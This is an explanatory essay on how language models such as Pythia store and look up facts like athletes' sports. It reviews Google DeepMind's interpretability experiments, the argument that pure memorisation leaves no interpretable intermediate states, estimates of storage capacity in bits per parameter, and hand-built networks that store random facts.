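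If a single early neuron gives access to what a model knows about Obama, that is the kind of sparsity Google DeepMind's team guessed was absent. It is also hard to reconcile with the low correlations for Michael Jordan, though the experiments differ in several ways. Multiplying an activation by −3 reverses the neuron's contribution and triples its strength, rather than only removing it. The study also used only two questions per entity, too few to show that one neuron matters equally for many facts.

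Many of the study's entities, such as Paris and Canada, have one-word names that may need little or no assembly. The neurons passed the check for 56 of 82 places but only 26 of 48 people. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, which passed for Troy and failed for Helen, so it may well respond to the word "Troy". In other model families, the causal effects were weaker and less consistent. The study is a good reason not to generalise from Pythia to all models, but it doesn't restore the case for single-step detokenization in Pythia.

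### The baseball neuron

Google DeepMind's team did find one meaningful neuron in Pythia's lookup layers. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89.3 per cent of the time (its ROC AUC as a classifier), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The neuron also affects the answer, raising the model's score for baseball and lowering its score for football through head 20 in layer 16. Mean-ablating the neuron increased the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. This is a large effect for one neuron out of about 50,000, but the model still answered correctly for most of the baseball players without it. Setting the neuron to zero raised the loss to 0.559, which illustrates why mean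 ablation is usually the fairer test.

Part of the neuron's job seems to be amplifying what earlier layers have computed. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it responds to roughly the same direction that it writes. When the team removed that direction from the neuron's input weights, along with two directions that promote baseball through head 20, the ROC AUC fell only from 88.7 to 83 per cent. The neuron can still detect baseball players from other information, which fits the idea of a lookup neuron reading codes.

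The neuron doesn't respond only to baseball. In news articles, it responded to baseball-like contexts and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the response to "goal" makes sense for a neuron that suppresses American football, because goals belong to soccer. That is possible, but American football has field goals, and the suggestion doesn't explain "External Links".

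The neuron is a small counterexample to the view that these layers contain no interpretable parts. It has an understandable role among athletes' names, and ablating it has the expected effect. But it covers only one of three sports, and we learn little from it about how the model distinguishes individual players.

### Signs of hashing

Later layers clearly use the outputs of earlier ones, so hash and lookup became the natural alternative. In the pure form of this hypothesis, the early layers store no facts about particular athletes. A probe trained on the hashes of some names should then not generalize to other names, because the hashes of two baseball players are no more alike than any other two hashes.

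Google DeepMind's team trained a probe on the residual stream after each layer, using the two-token names, and tested it on held-out names. The small dataset made the results noisy, so the team repeated this with ten random splits. The stream still contains the original name vectors, and a probe on those gets about 50 per cent accuracy. If the early layers do pure hashing, accuracy should stay near that level until the lookup begins and then rise sharply.

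Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers. The largest step was between layers 4 and 5, and the baseball neuron accounts for only part of it. Layer 5 may therefore specialise in lookup to some extent, but the earlier layers already add information about the sport, which is enough to reject pure hashing.

The sizes of the MLP outputs are also evidence against pure hashing. The team combined all the single-token first names and surnames in its dataset and separated the names of known athletes from the rest. MLP outputs had a noticeably larger norm, or length, for the known names. A layer that only hashed would have no way to distinguish the two groups. Some of the names treated as unknown probably belong to real people, but the team checked a sample with web searches and doesn't expect this to affect the result much.

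Surprisingly, the difference was already present in MLP layer 1, which is barely needed for the lookup. The team's explanation is that this layer helps later attention heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, but doesn't help determine the sport.

The best evidence for some kind of hashing comes from a test with scrambled names. If a layer's output were just the sum of a first-name part and a surname part, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same midpoint as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between the two midpoints and divided it by the distance found when it replaced the scrambled names with arbitrary unknown ones. The result is 0 if the layer fully preserves the linear structure, and close to 1 if the scrambled names are no more closely related to the originals than arbitrary names are.

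Most of the MLP layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, with layer 2 slightly lower. Any nonlinear layer would break the structure to some degree, so the team also ran the model with its MLP weights and biases randomly shuffled. The shuffled layers scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training has arranged the weights to separate names with shared tokens considerably more than a random arrangement would. This is better evidence that the model uses the separation than the nonlinearity alone would be.

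A layer that only looked up facts would also break the structure, because what it stores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan is unrelated to its response to the swapped names. But the team found no significant difference when it swapped surnames between unknown names instead. A layer that only did lookup should store nothing for those names, so this result favours a more general scrambling process.

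The residual stream changed less than the MLP outputs. Its score rose only from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6, because each layer adds its output to a stream that still contains the original name vectors. A neuron in layer 5 or 6 thus receives a mixture of scrambled and unscrambled information rather than the nearly orthogonal codes of the strong hypothesis. It could still pick out the scrambled part if that part lay mostly in separate directions from the unscrambled part.

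### Why partial hashing is hard to rule out

After these results, Google DeepMind's team turned instead to partial hashing, the hypothesis that the layers mostly hash and look up, but that the hashing layers also contain some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. The team had expected something like this, because nothing about gradient descent should keep information about athletes out of the early layers. Even if those layers only hashed at first, further training would probably make the codes of known people more prominent.

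Partial hashing is hard to test because it fits almost any result. Whether a probe finds a little information about the sport after layer 3 or a lot, the result can be explained by adjusting how purely the layers hash. The hypothesis sets no limit on how much information would count against it. Gradual amplification of the sport from layer to layer would also produce a rise in probe accuracy similar to the one expected from partial hashing.

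One of the team's experiments shows how hard it is to separate these accounts. The baseball neuron should use information specific to each athlete if layer 5 looks up individual athletes, but something that baseball players share if layer 5 only amplifies. The team took each athlete's residual stream and removed the part in the span of the other athletes' streams. With about 1,500 other athletes and 2,560 dimensions, this removed roughly 60 per cent of the dimensions. The baseball neuron still separated baseball players from other athletes using what was left, with a ROC AUC of about 60 per cent.

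The team later noticed that the remainder could still contain shared information, which weakens this result as evidence for lookup. For example, every baseball player's stream might be the same "plays baseball" vector plus a lot of random noise. The other streams would then contain the shared vector only in noisy form, so their span may not capture all of it. The part left in the remainder could let the neuron score above 50 per cent without using anything specific to the athlete.

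A more informative test might remove whatever a probe can use to read the sport after layer 4, then measure how well layers 5 and 6 recover it. Amplification predicts little recovery, while hash and lookup predicts a good deal. Experimenters would still have to decide in advance how much recovery counts as "mostly" lookup.

The data also limit what any such test can establish, because the team had only 1,500 facts for about 50,000 neurons. Each fact is a choice among three sports, so the answers contain at most about 2,400 bits in total, while the neurons' input and output weights come to about 256 million numbers. An account could therefore predict every athlete's sport correctly and still be wrong about how Pythia finds it.

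## The argument that memorisation leaves nothing to interpret

After months of inconclusive tests, Google DeepMind's team asked whether what it was looking for existed at all. In the fourth post of *Fact Finding*, the team argues that a network which only memorises has no meaningful intermediate states to find. This argument is conceptual, unlike the experiments on Pythia, so if it works it applies to any model.

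### Features of one athlete and features of many

The team defines a pure memorisation task as one in which the examples already seen don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", is a property specific to one example or a small cluster of closely related ones. A macrofeature is a property that many examples share and that could support generalisation. "The first name is George" is a macrofeature, but it isn't much use for predicting an athlete's sport.

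The post illustrates the difference with coloured points. In one dataset, the positions and colours are random, so a network can only memorise the colour of each point. In the other, the colours form a checkerboard of nine clusters. A network can then predict a new point's colour from its cluster, which makes "is in cluster 4" a relevant macrofeature.

The team counts only features available during the lookup. "Plays basketball" is therefore not a counterexample, even though many athletes share it and it is directly relevant to their sport, because it is the answer itself. The team also excludes anything the model could compute only from that answer, such as "plays basketball and is taller than 6 feet 8 inches".

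### The argument in steps

The argument then runs as follows:

1. In a pure memorisation task, no relevant macrofeature is available to the model before it has the answer.
2. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple steps, and the states between those steps have to be relevant macrofeatures.
3. So there is no circuit explanation of how a model performs a pure memorisation task, and the only explanation left is the full list of inputs and outputs.
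4. Looking up an athlete's sport is close enough to pure memorisation for this to apply.

The team expects to find some intermediate states. Pythia carries "first name is George" through to its output, but this reveals little about how it looks up an athlete's sport. The team expects other states to be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures, such as a neuron that is active for LeBron James, Babe Ruth and 300 other athletes with nothing in common. It also expects noisy versions of the answer, since the residual stream after two or three layers is a partial sum of what the lookup eventually produces. That fits the smooth rise in probe accuracy in Pythia.

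Even if every step is right, the argument only covers meaningful intermediate representations. The December 2023 claim was also about sparsity, and a network could satisfy these premises while using only a dozen neurons for each athlete. For text that a model has memorised word for word, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports circuits with at most 5 per cent of the connections between the model's components. Some of these circuits can both start and continue the recitation, while others can only continue it. This is a kind of sparsity in a memorisation task, but it doesn't show how many neurons matter inside a layer or whether their states mean anything.

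### Every neuron is a lookup table

The list of inputs and outputs is always available as an explanation, for a reason that has nothing to do with memorisation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. On the athletes in the dataset, the neuron is exactly:

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

Each athlete has one term, and only one term is non-zero on any input. A layer's output is a sum of such tables, and so is the final score for each sport. Training amounts to finding tables whose sum is high for the right sport and low for the other two.

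One can write any network on a finite set of inputs as a table in the same way. The team points out that one could restrict handwritten digit recognition to the 70,000 images in MNIST, a standard dataset, and describe each neuron by its 70,000 activations. A network that adds two whole numbers below 100 can likewise be written as a table with 10,000 entries, but nobody would explain it by listing them, because the four-word rule "add the two numbers" gives every entry.

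The claim that early layers are a lookup table is trivially true if it means only that someone could list their inputs and outputs. The substantive claim is that no description much shorter than the list exists, and whether that is true depends on which inputs the list covers.

For example, a neuron in MLP layer 2 of the reduced Pythia model takes as input the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. With 100 first names and 100 surnames, the table of its outputs for every full name has 10,000 entries. Apart from a rescaling of the input, each entry depends only on a score for the first name plus a score for the surname. These 200 scores, a bias and the formula for GELU reproduce the whole table, which gives a much shorter description of it even if the neuron has no meaning that anyone could state. In contrast, no simple arithmetic on the names of 1,500 real athletes will produce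 their sports.

### How long the list is

If the three sports are equally likely and unrelated to the names, each of the 1,500 facts takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, for a total of about 2,380 bits. The five MLP layers each have two 2,560 by 10,240 matrices, which gives roughly 110,000 weights for every bit.

A similar calculation underlies the work of Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, on how many facts a model can store. Suppose each of N known names has one of T values, chosen at random, and a model learns them all perfectly. If |W| is the number of different settings its weights can have, then:

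log₂|W| ≥ N log₂ T

There are Tᴺ possible lists that give each of N names one of T answers. Two different lists can't share a setting of the weights, so there must be at least Tᴺ settings. With 1,500 names and three sports, distinguishing that many settings takes about 2,380 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li note that no such bound can hold for a single fixed list, because an engineer could build that list into the architecture and the model would need no trained weights. An explanation can likewise omit the list by referring to a copy stored elsewhere. "Pythia gives each of these athletes the sport listed in Wikidata" is a very short description of what the model does, but only because Wikidata already contains the 2,380 bits.

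Without such outside help, no account that predicts all 1,500 answers can be much shorter than 2,380 bits, except to the extent that the names reveal the sport. That is only about 300 bytes, so the length of the list can't explain why the lookup was so hard to understand.

A mechanism can be understandable even if the list it stores is incompressible. For example, a hash table can store random facts with no pattern, but the code that stores and finds them may take only a few dozen lines, and a programmer can understand all of it. If Pythia's lookup is similarly orderly, one could describe it as a short procedure plus 2,380 bits of data. The calculation does not show whether such a procedure exists.

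The ratio of 110,000 weights per bit also doesn't show that most weights are unused. The five layers store much more than the sports of 1,500 people, and many different settings of the weights would give the same answers.

The team accepts that a large table could have a readable implementation, such as one neuron per entity. The team is pessimistic because that layout seems very inefficient and nothing in training obviously favours a readable layout.

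### How much the weights can hold

Measurements of storage capacity help to test the point about efficiency. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen attributes, such as birth dates, universities and employers, then used the models' losses to calculate how many bits they had learned. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

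Models without MLP layers stored as much as models with them after 1,000 presentations, although removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100 presentations. So a transformer can also store facts in its attention layers, even if Pythia looks up athletes' sports in its MLP layers.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. They measured memorisation by how much further they could compress a sequence with the model's help. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorisation.

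*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises these results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.78 bits for a family of small transformers, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights) on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last two figures are the most the experimenters managed to store with particular datasets and limited training, so the true capacities may be higher.

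At 2 bits per parameter, Pythia's five layers could hold about 524 million bits, and the athletes' sports would take up about 1/220,000 of that. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, each person's attributes take 47.6 bits. A neuron in Pythia has 5,120 input and output weights, so using one neuron per person would store less than 0.01 bits per weight, over 200 times below the measured capacity. A model that is close to full can't store most people's attributes this way. It could still use whole neurons for a few celebrities, about whom it probably stores far more than 47.6 bits.

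These estimates treat capacity as proportional to the number of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest model that memorised them all. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

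This is still subject to the counting bound, however. Each entity in these experiments is a single token, the embeddings are trainable, and the vocabulary grows with the dataset. For large datasets, the other weights are too few to hold most of the information, so most of it must be in the embedding table. Pythia has no single embedding row for "Michael Jordan", so the result may not apply to the layers that look him up.

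### Rules of thumb

Some real tasks come very close to pure memorisation. Language models can sometimes reproduce canary strings, which are random identifiers that people put in documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. Because the strings are random, no rule could help a model guess them.

Most facts are less arbitrary, and the team calls the middle ground "memorisation with rules of thumb". Its example is English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Similarly, the cultural origin of an athlete's name may be a clue to their sport. The team accepts that a model can use such macrofeatures and that researchers could reasonably look for them. But it argues that Pythia is much more accurate than these clues alone would allow, and that the exceptions still require pure lookup. The team also trained small networks on random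 labels, which leave no such clues to use.

The reply seems right for sports. A probe on the summed name tokens is about 50 per cent accurate. If it is equally reliable for every athlete, and the other two sports are equally likely, each fact takes 1.5 bits instead of 1.58, so the list is only about 5 per cent shorter. If the tokens instead determine the sport for a quarter of the athletes and give no information about the rest, accuracy is again 50 per cent and the list is 25 per cent shorter. In both cases, most of the list remains. The reply would be less convincing for something like a person's native language, which names often reveal.

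Training may also push models towards such rules. Morris and colleagues found that, on real text, models memorise until their capacity is full and then start to replace details of individual samples with general patterns. Language models train on far more text than they can store, so they probably learn many of the regularities among facts.

### Facts stored by way of other facts

Correlations between facts are a bigger problem for the argument. Whether a task is pure memorisation depends on which attribute is being looked up, but a model stores many attributes of the same person. Once the model has retrieved the fact that Michael Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls, that he played in the NBA and that his sport is basketball can be inferred without further information about him.

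If Pythia looked up a player's team first and derived the sport from it, "plays for the Bulls" would be a relevant macrofeature. Every Bulls player shares it, and the model would compute it before the answer, so the rule that excludes features computed from the answer wouldn't exclude it.

The team partly concedes this. In one of its examples, blue points are nearly always circles and red ones nearly always crosses, so memorising colour and shape together should take fewer resources than memorising each separately. The team counts this as memorisation with rules of thumb, and the argument doesn't rule out meaningful intermediate states in such cases.

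Some evidence suggests that transformers use such regularities. Basareh and colleagues built datasets with symmetric relations, where one fact implies its reverse, and with two-hop relations, where two facts imply a third. Models could memorise more of these facts than of random ones, which shows that they exploited the structure. They may have done this by computing one fact and deriving another from it, but they could also have arranged their embeddings to fit the pattern.

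In the Pythia ablations for Michael Jordan, "basketball" and "NBA" mostly depended on different neurons. I see no sign there that one fact leads to the other, though this is only one athlete.

One reader of the series suggested that models might use something like mnemonics. A person could remember that "VA==" stands for the letter T in base64, a way of writing data as text, by thinking of VAT, or value added tax. This is speculation, but it shows that a model could recall an arbitrary fact through steps that aren't arbitrary. Researchers could then read the intermediate states, though they might have to find a different coincidence for each fact.

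### A readable state for one person

The weakest premise is that a circuit explanation needs macrofeatures. "Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature that anyone can understand. A circuit that went from the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" to "is Michael Jordan", and then to "plays basketball", would be about as clear as a circuit can be. A lack of macrofeatures makes a network unreadable only if the network also mixes its microfeatures together arbitrarily. Pythia may do that, but the definition of memorisation doesn't imply that it does.

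The neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B are closer to the readable case. Barack Obama's neuron still ranked first for most variant spellings and phrasings of his name. Acronyms such as "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages gave similar results, so these neurons don't seem to depend on one exact sequence of tokens. In the test that replaced names with "X", a single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several raised this only to 42. Coverage was better for popular entities, as one would expect if a whole neuron takes up too much of the model's capacity to be used for an obscure one.

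A circuit with a separate state for each athlete would be no shorter than the 1,500-row table, so one could object that it is the same table. The team does allow for the full list as a limiting case of a circuit explanation. But the circuit would also show where in the weights each row is stored. A researcher could use it to delete one athlete's sport and predict what else would change, which they couldn't do with only the list of inputs and outputs.

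In a better reply, the team says it is fairly likely that a very wide sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many rarely active features, would find "is Michael Jordan" in Pythia. But if that feature is spread over many neurons, finding it doesn't explain how the weights compute it. This is a good reason to doubt that readable states are enough for understanding the weights, but not to think that memorisation rules such states out.

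### Organisation without readable states

The team also accepts that a lookup could be organised in an understandable way even if its intermediate states mean nothing. Its example is bagging, a method that combines many weak classifiers. Suppose 1,001 neurons each choose between two sports, and each is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This short description explains how the network works, even though studying any one neuron would reveal almost nothing.

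The team's practical objection is that there are endless hypotheses of this kind and no efficient way to search through them. Once an experiment refutes one, the next is often harder to test, as partial hashing was. The team also doubts that knowing the scheme would help much without meaningful intermediate states.

*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to construct an MLP that stores a given set of facts, with no retraining. The designers of such a layer know how it works, whether or not its neurons mean anything. A trained model may store facts quite differently, but the construction at least gives researchers a definite pattern to look for in its weights.

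There is also evidence of coarser organisation in trained weights. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights are changed in different directions. Changing weights that many inputs use affects the loss on many examples, while changing weights that store one memorised item affects very few. When the loss is averaged over a dataset, memorised content therefore lies mostly in flatter directions than shared computation does. This structure separates memorised content from everything else, but it doesn't explain how the memorised part works, and that part could still be an unreadable table.

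Google DeepMind also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. For a network trained only to reproduce a list, the result is obvious because each answer comes from its own entry. The result could be informative for a language model, which memorises facts as a by-product of predicting text, but it would explain the model's answers in terms of the training data, not the weights.

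### Early layers do more than recall facts

The December 2023 claim is about layers, but the argument covers only one of the tasks they perform. The early layers in Pythia that look up sports also process punctuation, common words and fragments of words, and some of this work follows rules. For example, a model that has learned how "un" changes an adjective can apply the rule to an adjective that never appeared with that prefix in its training data. Relevant macrofeatures, such as "is a negated adjective", would then be available to it.

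The team replies that an explanation of how the layers look up sports can ignore whatever else they represent, because it is irrelevant to that task. That is reasonable for explaining the sports lookup. But the team chose athletes because their sports are hard to guess from their names, so the task is a good test of pure memorisation but not typical of what early layers do.

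## Small networks that memorise random facts

Real facts contain patterns, such as surnames that hint at a person's sport, so structure in a language model's weights may reflect those patterns rather than how the model stores facts. Researchers can remove the patterns by training a small network on random data. They pair tokens at random, give each pair a random label and train the network to produce the label. The network can only memorise these labels, so any structure in its weights must come from how it stores them.

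Alongside its work on Pythia, Google DeepMind's team trained a small model to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. The team found it no easier to interpret, with no internal sparsity or meaningful intermediate states. The first post of *Fact Finding* mentions this in a sentence, but the team never published the experiments. A reader who asked the team about them reported in a comment that the team had run several and left them out because all the results were negative.

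This somewhat supports the team's guess, because a small network with one task and a complete list of facts should be about as easy to interpret as a memorising network can be. But without the details, we can't tell which kinds of structure the team looked for.

### A network for random pairs

In 2026, two interpretability researchers posted a more detailed study of the same problem. Their networks take two tokens and predict a label. They began with a one-layer transformer and trained many versions of it with different parts switched on or off. For each version, they searched for the largest number of random facts it could learn without a mistake.

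Adding an MLP layer made the biggest difference, increasing the number of facts memorised by 60 to 373 per cent. Normalisation, which rescales a vector before it enters the next layer, added 79 to 174 per cent in networks without an MLP layer but only 2 to 42 per cent in networks with one. Normalisation is also nonlinear, so it may partly substitute for an MLP layer. Choosing GELU over ReLU added at most 13 per cent. These figures exclude one unusual version, which memorised far fewer facts with ReLU than with GELU.

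The networks generally learned more facts when the researchers replaced attention with two embedding tables, one for each position, and added the vectors from each. This simplified network is very similar to the reduced version of Pythia, in which the MLP layers receive the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector.

But Pythia uses five MLP layers for the lookup, and the small network has only one, so it can't hash a name in one layer and look up the hash in the next. It can only show how facts might fit into a single layer. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes another single-layer model, for the later step of combining an entity with a question about it. It assumes that real models use several layers for this mainly to get more neurons, and that the layers hardly interact. That may be right for the later step, but cutting the paths between Pythia's early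 MLP layers damaged recall.

These experiments measure how many facts a network learns in training, which may be fewer than it could hold. One unusual version had an MLP layer and normalisation but no biases and no residual connection around the MLP layer. With ReLU, it did almost as badly as networks without an MLP layer. A reader of the post copied in the weights of a similar network that had learned 672 facts without normalisation. With those weights, this version got all 672 facts right, although it had never got beyond 504 through training. The copied weights still worked because normalisation in this version only multiplies all of an input's scores by the same positive number, so it can't change which label scores highest.

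The researchers also found that the number of facts a network could store grew roughly with the square of its width, divided by a logarithmic factor. Counting bits leads to the same expectation, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, and each fact takes more bits in wider networks, which had more labels to choose from. When the researchers required only 90 per cent accuracy, the fitted exponent was 1.97, so doubling the width let the network store about 3.9 times as many facts. Any scheme that uses a constant share of the available bits would produce the same curve, so the curve is weak evidence about which scheme the network uses.

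### Writing the weights by hand

The researchers then issued a challenge to write weights for this network, without using gradient descent, that store as many facts as the trained weights do. Solving equations and fitting by least squares are allowed, but general-purpose optimisers are not. They reason that anyone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to store them without training it.

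In their own attempt, each label gets a set of neurons that output zero on every fact with that label. Zero is a convenient marker because ReLU turns all negative numbers into exactly zero, while active neurons can have any positive value. If the scheme marked the right label with active neurons instead, a wrong label with a few very active neurons could outscore the right one.

One neuron per label would not be enough, since a neuron that adds two token scores can't pick out arbitrary pairs. Each label therefore needs several neurons, and there are too few neurons for every label to have its own. The construction works as follows:

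1. Give every label the same number of neurons, spreading them so that any two labels share as few as possible.
2. For each neuron, list the facts on which it must stay silent. Give a weight of −1 to the most common first tokens on the list, and do the same for the most common second tokens.
3. If a fact on the list still has no token with a weight of −1, give both of its tokens a weight of 0. Give all remaining tokens a weight of 1.
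4. Connect each label to its own neurons with a weight of −2, and to all other neurons with a weight of 0.

Suppose a neuron must stay inactive on four pairs: AP, AQ, BQ and CR. A is the most common first token and Q the most common second token, so both get −1. CR contains neither, so C and R get 0. The remaining tokens, B and P, get 1. The table shows the neuron's input for each possible pair.

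| | P (1) | Q (−1) | R (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (−1)** | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **B (1)** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **C (0)** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is inactive on all four listed pairs because none of them gives it a positive input. It is also inactive on AR and CQ, although this wasn't required. It is active on BP, BR and CP.

A label's score is −2 times the total activity of its neurons. The right label always scores 0 because all its neurons are inactive. A wrong label scores below 0 if any of its neurons is active. The network makes a mistake only when all of a wrong label's neurons are also inactive, so that it ties with the right label.

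Giving each label more neurons makes ties less likely. If each neuron were active on half of the unrelated facts, independently of the others, a wrong label with ten neurons would tie about once in 1,000 cases. But with more neurons per label, each neuron also serves more labels and has to stay inactive on more facts, so it is active less often. The researchers searched for the best compromise at each size.

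At 90 per cent accuracy, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as the hand-written ones, whose capacity grew almost as fast with width (an exponent of 1.93). At 100 per cent accuracy, the gap was a factor of about 27 and widened as the networks grew. When the researchers kept the hand-written input weights but trained the output weights, the gap was a factor of about 3.5 at either level of accuracy. These hybrid networks also stored many more facts than networks with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-written input weights are useful.

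### How trained weights differ

The researchers also compared their hand-written weights with trained ones. The hand-written input weights are all −1, 0 or 1. In a network trained on the same number of facts, the input weights formed three clusters, a narrow one at zero and a broader one on each side. In a network trained on as many facts as it could hold, they were much more spread out. Structure in the weights may therefore be easier to see when a network has spare capacity, but finding three clusters falls far short of explaining the weights.

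The output weights differ more. The hand-written ones take two values, while the trained ones had large positive and negative clusters and a small cluster at zero. The trained networks also seemed to identify labels by which neurons were active, the opposite of the hand-written scheme. So training seems to find a solution that is at least partly different from the hand-written construction, rather than a more efficient version of it.

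One of the researchers later reported in a comment that AI agents had found hand-written solutions that seemed to perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The researcher had not yet verified these solutions, and had since set the agents to look for solutions whose weights and activations also resembled those of trained networks. If the solutions hold up, they would close the gap in capacity, but the new goal suggests that the researcher did not consider matching capacity enough.

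### One neuron for every first token

The problem becomes much easier if the network has one more neuron than there are input tokens. The researchers describe a construction for this case that stores every possible pair without error. Each possible first token has its own neuron, and the extra neuron always outputs 1.

The first token selects its neuron by adding a large negative number to every other token's neuron, which ReLU then sets to zero. The second token adds the pair's label plus 1 to the remaining neuron, so if the label is 2, it adds 3. Labels are numbered from 0, and the extra 1 distinguishes label 0 from an inactive neuron.

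The output weights then have to turn this activation, h, into a choice of label. One way is to give label c the score:

2(c + 1)h − (c + 1)²

The selected neuron supplies the first term and the neuron that always outputs 1 supplies the second. With h = 3, the scores are:

| Label c | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 1 × 3 − 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 × 2 × 3 − 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 × 3 × 3 − 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 × 4 × 3 − 16 | 8 |
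| 4 | 2 × 5 × 3 − 25 | 5 |

Label 2 correctly gets the highest score. This works for any label because the score equals h² − (h − (c + 1))². Since h² is the same for every label, the score is highest when the subtracted term is smallest, which happens when c + 1 equals h.

This network only memorises random facts, but its weights are easy to read. The weight from second token j to the neuron for first token i is the label of the pair (i, j) plus one, so the matrix of these weights is the lookup table with one added to each entry. Only two neurons are active on any input, and one of them indicates that the first token is i. A network that only memorises unrelated facts can therefore still have sparse activations and readable intermediate states.

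A language model is unlikely to use this scheme. Pythia has too few neurons for it, with about 10,000 in each MLP layer and about 50,000 tokens. A reader pointed out that a smaller network could use the scheme by ignoring some of the first tokens, but it would then fail on every pair that starts with one of them. The scheme also requires great precision. With 1,000 labels, h can be as large as 1,000, and an error of just over half a unit, or 0.05 per cent, selects the wrong label. The researchers themselves think that training is unlikely to find anything like it.

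### Solving for the weights

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar idea. It uses a gated layer, where each neuron multiplies two numbers it computes from the input. In the simplest case, the input has a 1 for the first token, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. One factor passes through a ReLU, which leaves only the first token's neuron active. The other factor comes from a single weight, which stores the number for that pair of tokens.

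For more realistic inputs, the gating weights are chosen at random and kept fixed. The output then depends linearly on the remaining input weights, so each fact becomes one linear equation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons has 100,000 of these weights, enough to produce a chosen number for each of up to 100,000 facts.

An answer is a vector with many entries, though, and solving for each entry separately would require far too many weights. Dugan and colleagues therefore have the neurons produce a short code for the answer, which the output matrix expands into a full vector. This vector can be inexact, as long as it scores higher with the right answer than with any other. A random projection can usually compress F answers into codes of length proportional to log F and still keep them distinguishable, so the layer needs a number of weights proportional to F log F. If each weight holds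 a fixed number of bits, no scheme could use fewer, up to a constant factor.

The constant depends on how close together the answers are. An MLP that outputs the correct answer's own vector can still select the wrong answer. If one answer is the vector (1, 0) and another is (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) scores 1 with the first and 2 with the second, so the MLP selects the second. The best output for the first answer is (−1, 0), which scores −1 with the first and −2 with the second. Dugan and colleagues defined a measure of how easily a set of answers can be told apart in this way, and found that it predicts the size of MLP needed with an R² above 0.97. This held for trained MLPs as well as constructed ones. Because the measure applies beyond their own scheme, its success doesn't show that trained MLPs use that scheme.

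For evenly spread inputs and answers, the constructed MLPs needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained ones. Keeping the division into a short code and a decoder, but training both parts, reduced this to about four times as many. Most of the inefficiency therefore seems to come from how the construction sets its weights rather than from its use of a short code.

This construction solves the equations together, so changing one answer can change weights throughout the layer. That makes it hard to say where the layer stores any particular fact. A researcher who looked only at the finished weights would probably see no structure, even though the procedure that produced them is short and easy to describe.

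The 2026 study began adapting this method to pairs of tokens. The method assumes that its inputs are in general position, but sums of token vectors are not, because swapping two people's surnames leaves the total of their two vectors unchanged. In preliminary tests, the adapted version still stored more facts than the study's hybrid networks, though far fewer than trained ones. The study didn't adopt it because it seemed very unlike anything gradient descent would learn.

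### Comparing a query with every key

Another family of constructions treats the layer as an associative memory, which stores each fact as a separate term in a sum. The theory starts with a single matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Each k is a key and each v is its value. Multiplying W by a query q gives the sum of the values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with q.

The limit of d keys for a matrix with d inputs applies to exact recall, but a language model only needs the right answer to score highest. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that under this weaker requirement a d by d matrix can store nearly d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if the keys and values point in random directions and each key has a different value. A 100 by 100 matrix could then store thousands of facts instead of 100,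 though the theorem doesn't give an exact number.

They proved a similar result for MLP layers, whose capacity is also nearly proportional to the number of parameters. A single step of gradient descent on a simple loss yields the matrix above, so training could at least produce this kind of memory. They also showed that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, so a layer with enough capacity to store a set of facts may not be the layer that stores them.

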